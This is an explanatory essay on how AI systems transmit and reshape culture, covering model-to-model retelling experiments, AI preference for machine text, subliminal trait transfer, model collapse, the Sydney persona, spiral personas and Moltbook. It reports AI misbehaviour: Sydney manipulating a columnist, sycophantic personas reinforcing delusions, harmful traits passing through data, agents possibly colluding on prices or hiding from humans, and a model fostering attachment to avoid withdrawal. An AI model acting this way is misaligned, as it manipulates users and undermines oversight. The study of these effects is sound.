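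Suppose people retell a health story that makes either a hedged claim (sweeteners may help people lose weight) or a definite one (they do help). At each retelling, a hedged claim becomes definite with probability 0.3, and a definite claim becomes hedged with probability 0.1. If a share p of the stories are definite now, the share after the next retelling is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

The table shows the share of definite stories from two opposite starting points.

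| Retellings | If every story starts hedged | If every story starts definite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |

Both columns approach 75 per cent, where as many stories become definite as become hedged. If the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.01, the long-run share would be the same, but the gap between the columns would take about 17 retellings to halve instead of fewer than two. A weak tendency can therefore determine the outcome if it acts for long enough and nothing opposes it. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things, and even weak shared leanings predicted which categories the groups settled on.

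Now suppose machines have the opposite tendency, making a hedged claim definite with probability 0.1 and a definite claim hedged with probability 0.3. If machines did half of the retelling, the long-run share of definite stories would be 50 per cent, and if they did all of it, 25 per cent. If they changed claims only a tenth as often and did half of the retelling, the share would fall only to 70 per cent, because people would still make most of the changes.

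Premise 4 is about selection, but biased rebuilding can also make some variants more common. Researchers can test this broader version of the premise by passing the same material along chains of machines and seeing what it becomes.

### Stories that language models retell

In an early test, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories that other researchers had already passed along chains of people. Like people, the model kept more of the material that was negative, concerned threats or social relationships, or fitted gender stereotypes. This is unsurprising because language models learn from text that people wrote. It is only mildly reassuring, because a model with the same biases as people would also spread frightening rumours.

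In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains. They gave a language model a human-written text, passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this until the text had been rewritten 50 times. They used six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B), 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Software scored each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

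To find the attractors, they fitted a straight line relating a text's final score to its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score.

The formula for the health story has the same form, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.6 for a single retelling. If each new chain began where the last one ended, the score would approach I / (1 − s), here 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. When the strength is 1, the starting text does not affect the final score.

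Attractors were strongest when the model could continue the text freely and weakest when it had to rephrase it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. The attractor for length differed between models. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them, so a population that used several models would end up with texts of intermediate length.

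The result of one rewrite was often a poor guide to the result of many. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model, but after nine rewrites Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. Companies mostly test their models on single answers, so they could miss tendencies that matter only when models rewrite one another's work.

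Perez and colleagues also compared models before and after the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for reading difficulty. They suggest this is because nearly everyone dislikes abuse, while people differ about how difficult a text should be. If so, human preferences partly determine how texts change when models retell them.

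The method's single straight line can't represent the positivity scores from either Llama model, which clustered around two separate values. The researchers also ran no chains of people on the same texts, so the experiment shows how these models change the texts but not how much the results would have differed with people.

### What a hundred retellings remove

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and measured changes that matter more to readers. Each copy of the model received a message and was told to share its important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran each 100-step chain 100 times.

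One set of chains began with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 of its details. On average, 8.8 survived in a final text of about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, and the council's six-to-three vote survived in 30 per cent of chains. Quotations, percentages and hedged statements usually disappeared within a few steps. A reader of the final text would know what the city was doing but little about who objected or why.

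Another experiment used ten versions of a text on sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absurdly confident. Their assertiveness scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. All ten ended near 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. The model made cautious texts more confident and confident texts more cautious. Ghafouri and Ferrara contrast this with retelling by people, which typically changes information in one direction.

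Making every text moderately confident removes information. Readers need to be able to tell a claim with overwhelming evidence from one with flimsy evidence, but after 100 steps, both would have been worded with almost the same confidence in these texts.

A third text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. By the end, the texts retained on average fewer than one of the three views, and the share that acknowledged any trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 per cent. The texts increasingly presented the subject as a framework with principles to follow rather than as a disagreement between people. They took sides only slightly more than the original did. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed views that survived in other words.

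They then gave people either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chains. People found the retold versions more credible and polished but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that machine retelling can make people worse off, because readers learned less from the retold versions but trusted them more.

But this evidence is limited. An instruction to share the important parts encourages a model to leave things out, and few real messages pass through 100 models. Ghafouri and Ferrara acknowledge that people's retellings also become simpler and lose their sources and signs of doubt. Without chains of people given the same article and instruction, we can't tell whether the machines did worse.

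### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. The researchers repeated this cycle 100 times for each of 100 varied opening sentences, at seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's descriptions.

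One loop began with a prime minister studying documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. The 700 loops ended in about a dozen kinds of scene, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call these results "visual elevator music". Increasing the randomness made consecutive pictures differ more, but the loops still ended in much the same scenes.

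The pattern also appeared with every combination of four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the content changed between steps, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2 per cent. This suggests that the amount of change depends more on what the describing model mentions than on how the generator draws it.

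The number 12 deserves some caution because the method used to obtain it divides any collection into groups, and some of these groups are broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. Many opening sentences also described plans or feelings that no picture could fully show. In loops of up to 1,000 steps, the scenes sometimes changed suddenly to another generic scene after several hundred steps, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*.

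Hintze told Scimex that he thinks much of the convergence comes from the training images, which reflect what people choose to photograph. People also tend to converge on certain kinds of images and stories, and their drawings become simpler as they pass from person to person. The lighthouses therefore partly reflect human taste, which the loops exaggerate.

In *‘Visual elevator music’*, a commentary on the experiment, Elgammal (2026) points out that the pictures converged although nobody retrained the models on their own output. He also notes that captions lose detail no matter who writes them. He concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening, but the experiment can't show that, because hardly anyone lets two models exchange pictures a hundred times without choosing, editing or starting again.

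### Chains that include a person

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people take part. Each chain produced a story in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Some chains had only people and some had only AI agents. In the rest, people did one kind of work (planning, drafting, reviewing or revising) and AI agents did everything else. The study used 427 stories and 333 participants, and other people rated the stories for creativity.

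Stories from the all-AI chains scored higher for creativity than those from the all-human chains, but were more alike. People more often cut or transformed what they received, while the AI agents tended to keep it and elaborate on it. The stories became more varied when people wrote the plan or did the final revisions. Human revisions made them less creative, but stories with a human plan were as creative as those by AI alone.

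The variety that human planners introduced was still there after five stages of AI work. In the health story example, the starting point also still matters after a few retellings, and for longer if each retelling changes little. Most cultural products pass through a model a few times at most, so the results of Li and colleagues are probably a better guide to the near future than loops of 100 steps. People added much less variety by drafting or reviewing than by planning, which suggests that the stage at which they take part matters. But the study had only about two dozen chains of each kind, and each produced a short story that nobody had a stake in.

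### Which texts models choose

Machines also select among finished texts. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a language model. The descriptions covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote descriptions and chose among them. Thirteen research assistants faced similar choices without knowing who had written what.

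The table shows how often people and models chose the model's description.

| Item described | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, models preferred GPT-4's descriptions while people preferred the human ones. For papers and films, people also preferred GPT-4's descriptions, but less strongly than the models did. Some models may prefer GPT-4's text more strongly than these figures show, because models often chose whichever text came first. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining cases picks GPT-4's text 90 per cent of the time. If researchers show it each pair in both orders, as Laurito and colleagues did, it will pick GPT-4's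 text only 58 per cent of the time overall.

The human figures are much less certain, because only six people judged each kind of item and none of them was shopping. In a letter, a critic suggested that models may simply write effectively. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reply to Yu et al* that this was why they had counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded people's. They agreed that the test should be repeated with larger and more diverse groups of people.

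*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) offers some support from better-qualified judges. It compared how models and human experts rated written feedback to students. The models rated their own feedback higher than the experts did, and rated feedback from teaching assistants lower. This may be because models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, transformation and selection by machines would both favor the style that models tend to produce.

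Models don't seem to favour their own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the experiments by Laurito and colleagues. After allowing for how appealing each model's texts were to the other models and how much each model leaned towards machine text in general, he found that models chose their own texts only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 per cent confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). For products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time.

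A taste shared across models gives more reason to worry that AI will separate culture from human welfare than self-preference does. If each model favoured its own output, these biases would partly cancel wherever several models were in use, but a shared taste lets the same style succeed with all of them.

Newer models may have different preferences from older ones. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family of models 0.34 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored texts from its own family 0.28 points lower. These results are about favouritism between model families, so they don't show whether newer models still prefer machine text to human text.

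*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a related test, which the researchers repeated in January 2026 with six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. When they asked the models how far they trusted algorithms and human experts, only GPT-5 leaned significantly towards algorithms. There is about a one in four chance that at least one of six models would do so by luck at the usual significance threshold. When the models had to act on their trust, they behaved noticeably differently from the 2024 models, so the percentages that Laurito and colleagues found shouldn't be treated as constants.

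### Conventions and cooperation among model agents

Chains and paired choices leave out how members of a group influence one another. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had groups of agents built on Llama and Claude models play a naming game. In each round, two agents chose a name from a list and earned points if they chose the same one. No agent could see the whole group, yet each group came to agree on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. A committed minority could also replace the group's convention with its own.

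The names were arbitrary, so the choice between them did not affect anyone's welfare. But the experiment shows that tests of a single model can miss a bias that appears only when many copies interact.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether agents learn to cooperate over generations. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs, where one agent could give away some of its units and the other received double the amount given. The group does best if everyone gives, but each agent gains by keeping its own units. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

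Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents did not. In the best run for each model, the average donation rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation began by giving 20 per cent, and one from the tenth began by giving 6 per cent.

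The results also varied between runs of the same model. Cooperation grew in the three Claude runs where first-generation agents gave between 50 and 54 per cent on average, but not in the two where they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't grow if initial giving is below some threshold. With only five runs, this is just a plausible guess, but it would mean that where a group of agents starts can affect where it ends up, which wasn't the case for the stories in the two-column table.

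Selection favoured the richest agents in every group, so it can't by itself explain why the models differed. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. This looks like attraction, since each model tended to shift the strategies it received in its own direction. Vallinder and Hughes haven't tested this explanation separately from the others.

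The models differed even more when agents could punish one another. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer, while Claude agents hardly ever punished and became somewhat richer. Neither result is clearly good or bad for people. Cooperating agents could reduce traffic jams, but Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for rival companies could also cooperate to raise prices.

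### Effects on people's welfare

Most of the measured differences concern style and variety. Similar stories or repeated pictures of lighthouses may bore people without harming them. The differences are also closer to human concerns than the phrase "unrelated to human welfare" suggests. Machine attractors overlap with human ones, and most people would welcome at least one of them, the fall in toxicity. The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of premise 4, in which machines favour some things more than people do, but these biases still come largely from human writing and ratings.

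Two of the differences could affect welfare more directly, because readers who trust a retold text more while learning less from it may make worse decisions about their health or their vote. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured readers' memory and opinions of the texts, but not what the readers did afterwards.

The preference for machine writing could also cost people money. In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, both descriptions were of the same product, but a real shopping assistant chooses between different products and might pick a worse one because its description is in a familiar style. Nobody has measured how much worse a product could be and still be chosen for its description.

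For sellers, the cost is easier to see. Laurito and colleagues expect a "gate tax", by which they mean that people would have to pay for a good language model to write for them or lose business to those who did. The figures for GPT-4's product descriptions give a rough idea of when this would begin. If models make a share q of all choices, the machine's description wins with probability

0.36(1 − q) + 0.89q,

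which passes one half when q is about 0.26. The estimate depends on six people's tastes and on models that newer ones have replaced. But if it is even roughly right, sellers would gain by switching to machine-written descriptions once AI assistants made just over a quarter of the choices, even though most of their human customers would still prefer the old ones.

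## Patterns that persist through training data and AI personas

In the chains of stories and pictures, researchers passed each result from one model to the next. Outside the laboratory, much of this transmission happens through the web. People write about a model's odd behaviour, and companies train later models on what they wrote. A variant could therefore persist in models even after the people who first spread it have stopped.

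### How one model's output reaches another

Patterns usually persist by the following route. A model produces an answer that someone finds funny, alarming or useful, and that person or a journalist publishes it. A company then collects the page as training data, or a search system retrieves it to answer a question. A model then produces something similar, which somebody else may notice.

Retrieval is fast and easy to reverse. A search system can quote an article the day after it appears, and it stops when the company drops the article from its results. Training takes months to have any effect, but then every copy of the model has the pattern, which is much harder to remove.

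Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model's striking answer leads to 20 web pages, that one page in 50 affects a later model, and that each page that affects one leads to three more striking answers. One answer then has 20 × 0.02 × 3 = 1.2 successors on average, and the pattern spreads. If it leads to only 10 pages, it has 0.6 successors and the pattern dies out. The number of pages probably falls with each round, since people write about odd answers partly because they are new.

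### Glue on pizza

The glue recipe went through this loop at least once. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, to everyone in the United States. One of them recommended about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to the Reddit joke, then about a decade old.

Google soon stopped showing Overviews for the searches that had produced the advice, according to 9to5Google. In June, former Google employee Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reports that the Overview recommended glue again, this time based on news articles about the original mistake. Roytburg's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (2024) describes how The Verge got the same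 answer, with a citation to Business Insider.

That much is well documented, but the role of training is not. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit writes that the journalist's article got into training data. In *AI Overviews*, a statement published soon after the first mistakes, however, Google says that Overviews don't simply generate text from training data but summarise the top search results, which here included sarcastic forum posts. Retrieval is enough to explain the second round too, since the articles were only weeks old and the Overview linked to them. McMillen's question also assumed that glue belongs on pizza.

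This may not have required a language model. Android Authority tried the same search and got no Overview, but an older Google feature, which highlights text from web pages without generative AI, displayed "an eighth of a cup" from a recent article.

Google ended the episode by changing its search system. It limited satire and forum posts as sources, detected more nonsensical questions and showed Overviews for fewer searches. Estimates of the drop vary widely. Roytburg cites research by the marketing company BrightEdge in which the share of searches with Overviews fell from 84 to 15 per cent, a finding Google disputed. Android Authority reports a fall from 27 to 11 per cent. Fortune's reporters couldn't reproduce the glue advice.

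The three conditions for a full host are retention, onward transmission and variation that affects spread, and machines clearly met only the transmission condition. Google's system passed the recipe on, but the recipe stayed on web pages and there is no sign that a model retained it. The recipe's absurdity helped it spread, but only because people enjoyed writing about it.

### Sydney

The Bing Chat persona called Sydney is a better candidate. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists the main events. Microsoft announced its new AI search on 7 February 2023, and by 10 February users had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. On 14 February Ars Technica reported that the chatbot had reacted wildly to one of the site's articles about it. On 16 February the New York Times published a long conversation in which Sydney told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged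 him to leave his wife.

Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, think the Sydney persona arose by accident from a long and strange set of instructions, flaws in the model's training, and flaws in how Microsoft selected the model's words. Within a few weeks, Microsoft had changed Bing so that users could no longer call up Sydney. By then, its conversations had spread across social media, blogs and newspapers.

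Traces of Sydney have appeared in models that have no connection with Bing. In an article excerpted by Longreads, Roose writes that for months readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. More than a year after Sydney, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose, and it wrote several paragraphs ending with "I hate Kevin Roose." The essayist Gwern reports in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that the most striking imitations of Sydney came from the base version of the largest Llama 3.1 model, before fine-tuning.

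Milička and Bednářová studied this more systematically. They asked 12 models for fairy tales about pairs of animals, many of them with a hidden message about people and AI. Each model received each request once with no instructions about its identity, once with Bing's original instructions and once with only the words "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals, this came to 4,536 requests. Some of the "You are Sydney" stories contained the strings of short, parallel sentences for which Sydney was known. In a story by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, a character confesses: "I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake. I need help."

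These models presumably picked up Sydney from text about it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, a name could be enough to make a model simulate a different character.

Nobody has compared models trained with and without the Sydney transcripts. Milička and Bednářová give examples of the style without measuring how common it is, and many models use short parallel sentences when they write about feelings. Their collection would allow a partial test, because it includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained mostly on text that predates Sydney. If "You are Sydney" changed the newer models' stories much more than the older ones', the transcripts would be the likely reason.

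Developers have limited the Sydney persona by training their chatbots to behave differently. When Milička and Bednářová used Bing's original instructions, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet replied that it was Claude and then wrote the story anyway. Gwern predicted that Sydney would remain in later commercial models but become hard to bring out, and that it would be stronger in Llama 4 because that model would also learn from screenshots. Gwern offers no tests of these predictions.

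Models seem to retain Sydney, but they pass it on mainly when people ask for it and publish the result. Sahoo's account includes users who set out to provoke the persona and journalists who wrote about it, although he describes it as a strain spread "not by humans but by the AI training loop itself". Sydney's threats and declarations of love made people share it, so its traits affected its spread. There is no evidence that these traits helped it spread from model to model, where developers were working against it.

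Newspaper archives would have preserved Sydney anyway, but only the models let anyone revive some version of it with three words.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sydney reached later models through text about Sydney. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass through text that doesn't mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another experiment, the first model had learned to give harmful answers. The copy trained on its numbers gave harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

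The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, and Cloud and colleagues explain why. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, w, and making the teacher love owls changes its weights to w + d. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights from w towards w + d, and so towards a love of owls. A student that starts with different weights would have to change them in a different direction to produce the same lists, and that change needn't make it love owls.

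Researchers still disagree about how strict this condition is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start with the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions when they used the number method on small Pythia models, some of which started with different weights or were trained on their texts in a different order. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every student in a comparison group, and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

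| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of texts | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of texts | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared origin, but without one the effect was usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to come after training so long that the students became worse at ordinary language.

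Companies often train a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information than the words the teacher chose. Tang and colleagues found that, with this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of the signal may have been explicit, because the probabilities included those for animal names. In a related experiment, when the researchers left those names out, a small Pythia model passed almost none of its preference to a larger one.

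Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments the effect depended on the size of that set, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 13 per cent when it had none, close to its original 9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all of a small model's weights, so it isn't only a product of LoRA, but it seems fragile.

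Here a model retains a trait and passes it on without anybody noticing. But the love of owls didn't make the lists more likely to be chosen. The researchers chose them, and lists from a model that loved wolves would have served equally well. A trait could still become common by accident if companies trained many models on the output of one that was good at mathematics, for example. The new models would pick up its other traits too, as people do when they copy a successful neighbour. Companies commonly train new models on output from their own older ones, which are also the models most likely to share an origin with the new ones.

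### Why rare patterns tend to disappear

If models learned mostly from other models, many patterns would vanish. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. The text became worse with each generation, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval churches had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

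Rare patterns disappear first, for the same reason that random drift removes rare names. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an idea, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the idea at exactly the right rate, there is a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, that the next 1,000 documents will lack it, and then it can't come back.

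Keeping the human text prevents most of this. When Shumailov and colleagues included a tenth of the original articles in every round, quality fell much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two policies, replacing the old data in each round and adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after n rounds n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

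1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, because the newest data are only 1/n of the total. After 100 rounds the error is 100 times as large under the first policy and about 1.6 times as large under the second. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

The second policy is closer to how the web works, where old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. Collapse therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast for culture, though culture could still lose some variety as the human share of new text falls. Collapse also means that most variants can't yet persist through models alone. Sydney is a rare pattern that survives in training data largely because companies keep collecting what people wrote about it, and the same policy preserves rare languages and obscure facts.

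### Spiral personas

In spring 2025, some ChatGPT users began saying online that their chatbot had awakened. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read the posts of hundreds of Reddit users, perhaps more than a thousand. She found personas that wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and especially spirals, and she named them spiral personas. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the beginning of April. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

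Many of these users went on to post on the persona's behalf, and they posted less and less about their earlier interests. Some published what Lopez calls seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others saved spores, files that describe a specific persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also started forums and wrote manifestos, many with the stated aim of getting spiral ideas into the training data of future models.

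Of the cases here, this one looks most like Kulveit's prediction that some variants will persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them through AI. Spores retain the persona, and seeds pass it on. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, a later model, about half produced something like the expected persona. She says users also design and test seeds before sharing them, which would favour the ones that work.

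It is less clear that the personas descend from one another. Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. This looks more like long GPT-4o conversations converging on the same themes than like copying. To show inheritance, researchers would need to start many conversations from different seeds and check whether each persona resembled its own seed more than the other seeds. They would also need ordinary prompts about consciousness for comparison. It is unknown whether the manifestos have influenced later models.

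Lopez didn't count cases, so her work can't show how common they are. She also had no comparison group, which makes her list of risk factors tentative. It includes psychedelic drugs, heavy cannabis use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. She found that outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She considers most of the personas harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, though psychosis was uncommon. Readers can't check that judgement because she chose not to describe individual users' delusions, partly to protect their privacy.

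In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.33 per cent of people, so many ChatGPT users would have a mental illness even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Nobody knows how many of the people in OpenAI's estimates had met a spiral persona.

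### What else could explain them

Sycophancy is an alternative explanation. Chatbots learn partly from users' approval, so they tend to agree with people and flatter them. When a user hopes that the machine is conscious, the user and the chatbot encourage each other. Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiral ideas and seemed to mirror their users' views, which fits this explanation. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update of GPT-4o at the end of April 2025, but by then the increase was already weeks old. Lopez thinks an update of 27 March is a likelier cause. Some users credited a feature introduced on 10 April, which let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain why people with very different interests ended up with spirals.

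The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues suggests that spiral personas are role-play. There are many stories about machines that wake up, and a mystical conversation may lead a model to continue in the voice of such a character. This would explain Lopez's finding that people who try can fairly easily get a spiral persona from almost any model. She adds that GPT-4o was practically the only model to adopt one unprompted, so something in its training probably mattered too.

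Prior vulnerability would explain who became involved but not the timing, because people were already taking drugs and reading about mysticism before April 2025. Vulnerability may have determined which users were affected once a change to GPT-4o had made such conversations more likely.

One of Lopez's readers thought parasitism was the wrong comparison. The reader argued that if people believe a conscious being is in distress, posting its messages is a kind of altruism, even if the belief is false. The reader compared the post to an account of Christianity that describes Christians building churches and repeating certain texts but never mentions what they believe. Another reader replied that versions that claim to be conscious will spread better whether or not the claim is true, and that this is worth knowing. The two views are compatible, since kind people can spread a false belief by acting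 on it and be worse off as a result.

Lopez answered that the hosts' consent doesn't settle the matter, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy too. She also thought users acted partly out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the personas had encouraged.

*Persona Parasitology* takes the more useful approach of deriving predictions from the comparison between personas and parasites. If the comparison holds, personas that seriously harm their users should disappear from the forums sooner than those that leave people well enough to keep posting, so the surviving personas should become milder over time. If the personas are explained by sycophancy instead, there should be no such trend as long as the model stays the same. Old forum posts might be enough to test this.

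The personas declined in August 2025. Some users had already left, most often because they caught the chatbot in an obvious lie. Lopez attributes the wider decline to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August. New cases still appeared after that date, but the personas' dependence on one company's product was a serious weakness.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users wrote that they were grieving for a friend or partner. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Lopez suspects that this wasn't just luck, and warns that future models will learn from their training data that fostering such attachment can get a model restored.

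The campaign shows that people will make an effort to keep a model running. But a simpler explanation for the outcome than the model recruiting its supporters is that a company took away a product its customers liked and gave in when they complained. Coca-Cola did the same in 1985, when it changed its recipe and brought the old one back after 79 days of complaints.

Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that people were invested in the model mainly because they had built their work around it or were attached to it as a companion. Many were angry above all that OpenAI had given them no choice. These are ordinary reasons to complain, although the attachment was stronger than most people feel towards software.

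Attachment alone isn't evidence of harm. Companionship may have done some of these people good, and its sudden loss hurt them. The most serious allegations come from lawsuits in which families claim that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. These claims concern particular conversations and don't show how the model affected its typical user.

In February 2026 OpenAI again removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. A small, devoted following had delayed the removal by about six months.

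GPT-4o meets the three requirements only in part. People campaigned for the model because of its warm manner, and OpenAI retained it. But the campaign restored access to an existing model and didn't create new ones with the same manner. That could happen if a company trained a successor to please the people who had complained, and customers would then have done the selecting.

### Networks of agents

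People had to carry all the patterns described so far from one conversation to another. Moltbook, a site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, seemed to remove that step when it opened in January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its owner's computer and keep notes between sessions. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million agents. Some posts announced a religion about lobsters, and others discussed how to hide from humans.

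The number of agents was misleading. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them all, an average of 88 agents each, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of the activity on Moltbook was directed by people. An OpenClaw agent left to itself checks the site at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that its owner has stepped in. Li applied this test to about 22,000 agents and traced six of the posts and themes that attracted the most attention. None came from an agent clearly acting by itself, and three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human direction. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments.

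Posting times are only indirect evidence of human involvement. An owner can tell an agent in advance to start a religion and then leave it alone, so the agent would post a human idea on a regular schedule. An agent might also post irregularly for technical reasons. Li's method could therefore misjudge a particular account in either direction, but it is enough to undermine the claim that the famous posts showed a machine culture arising without human help.

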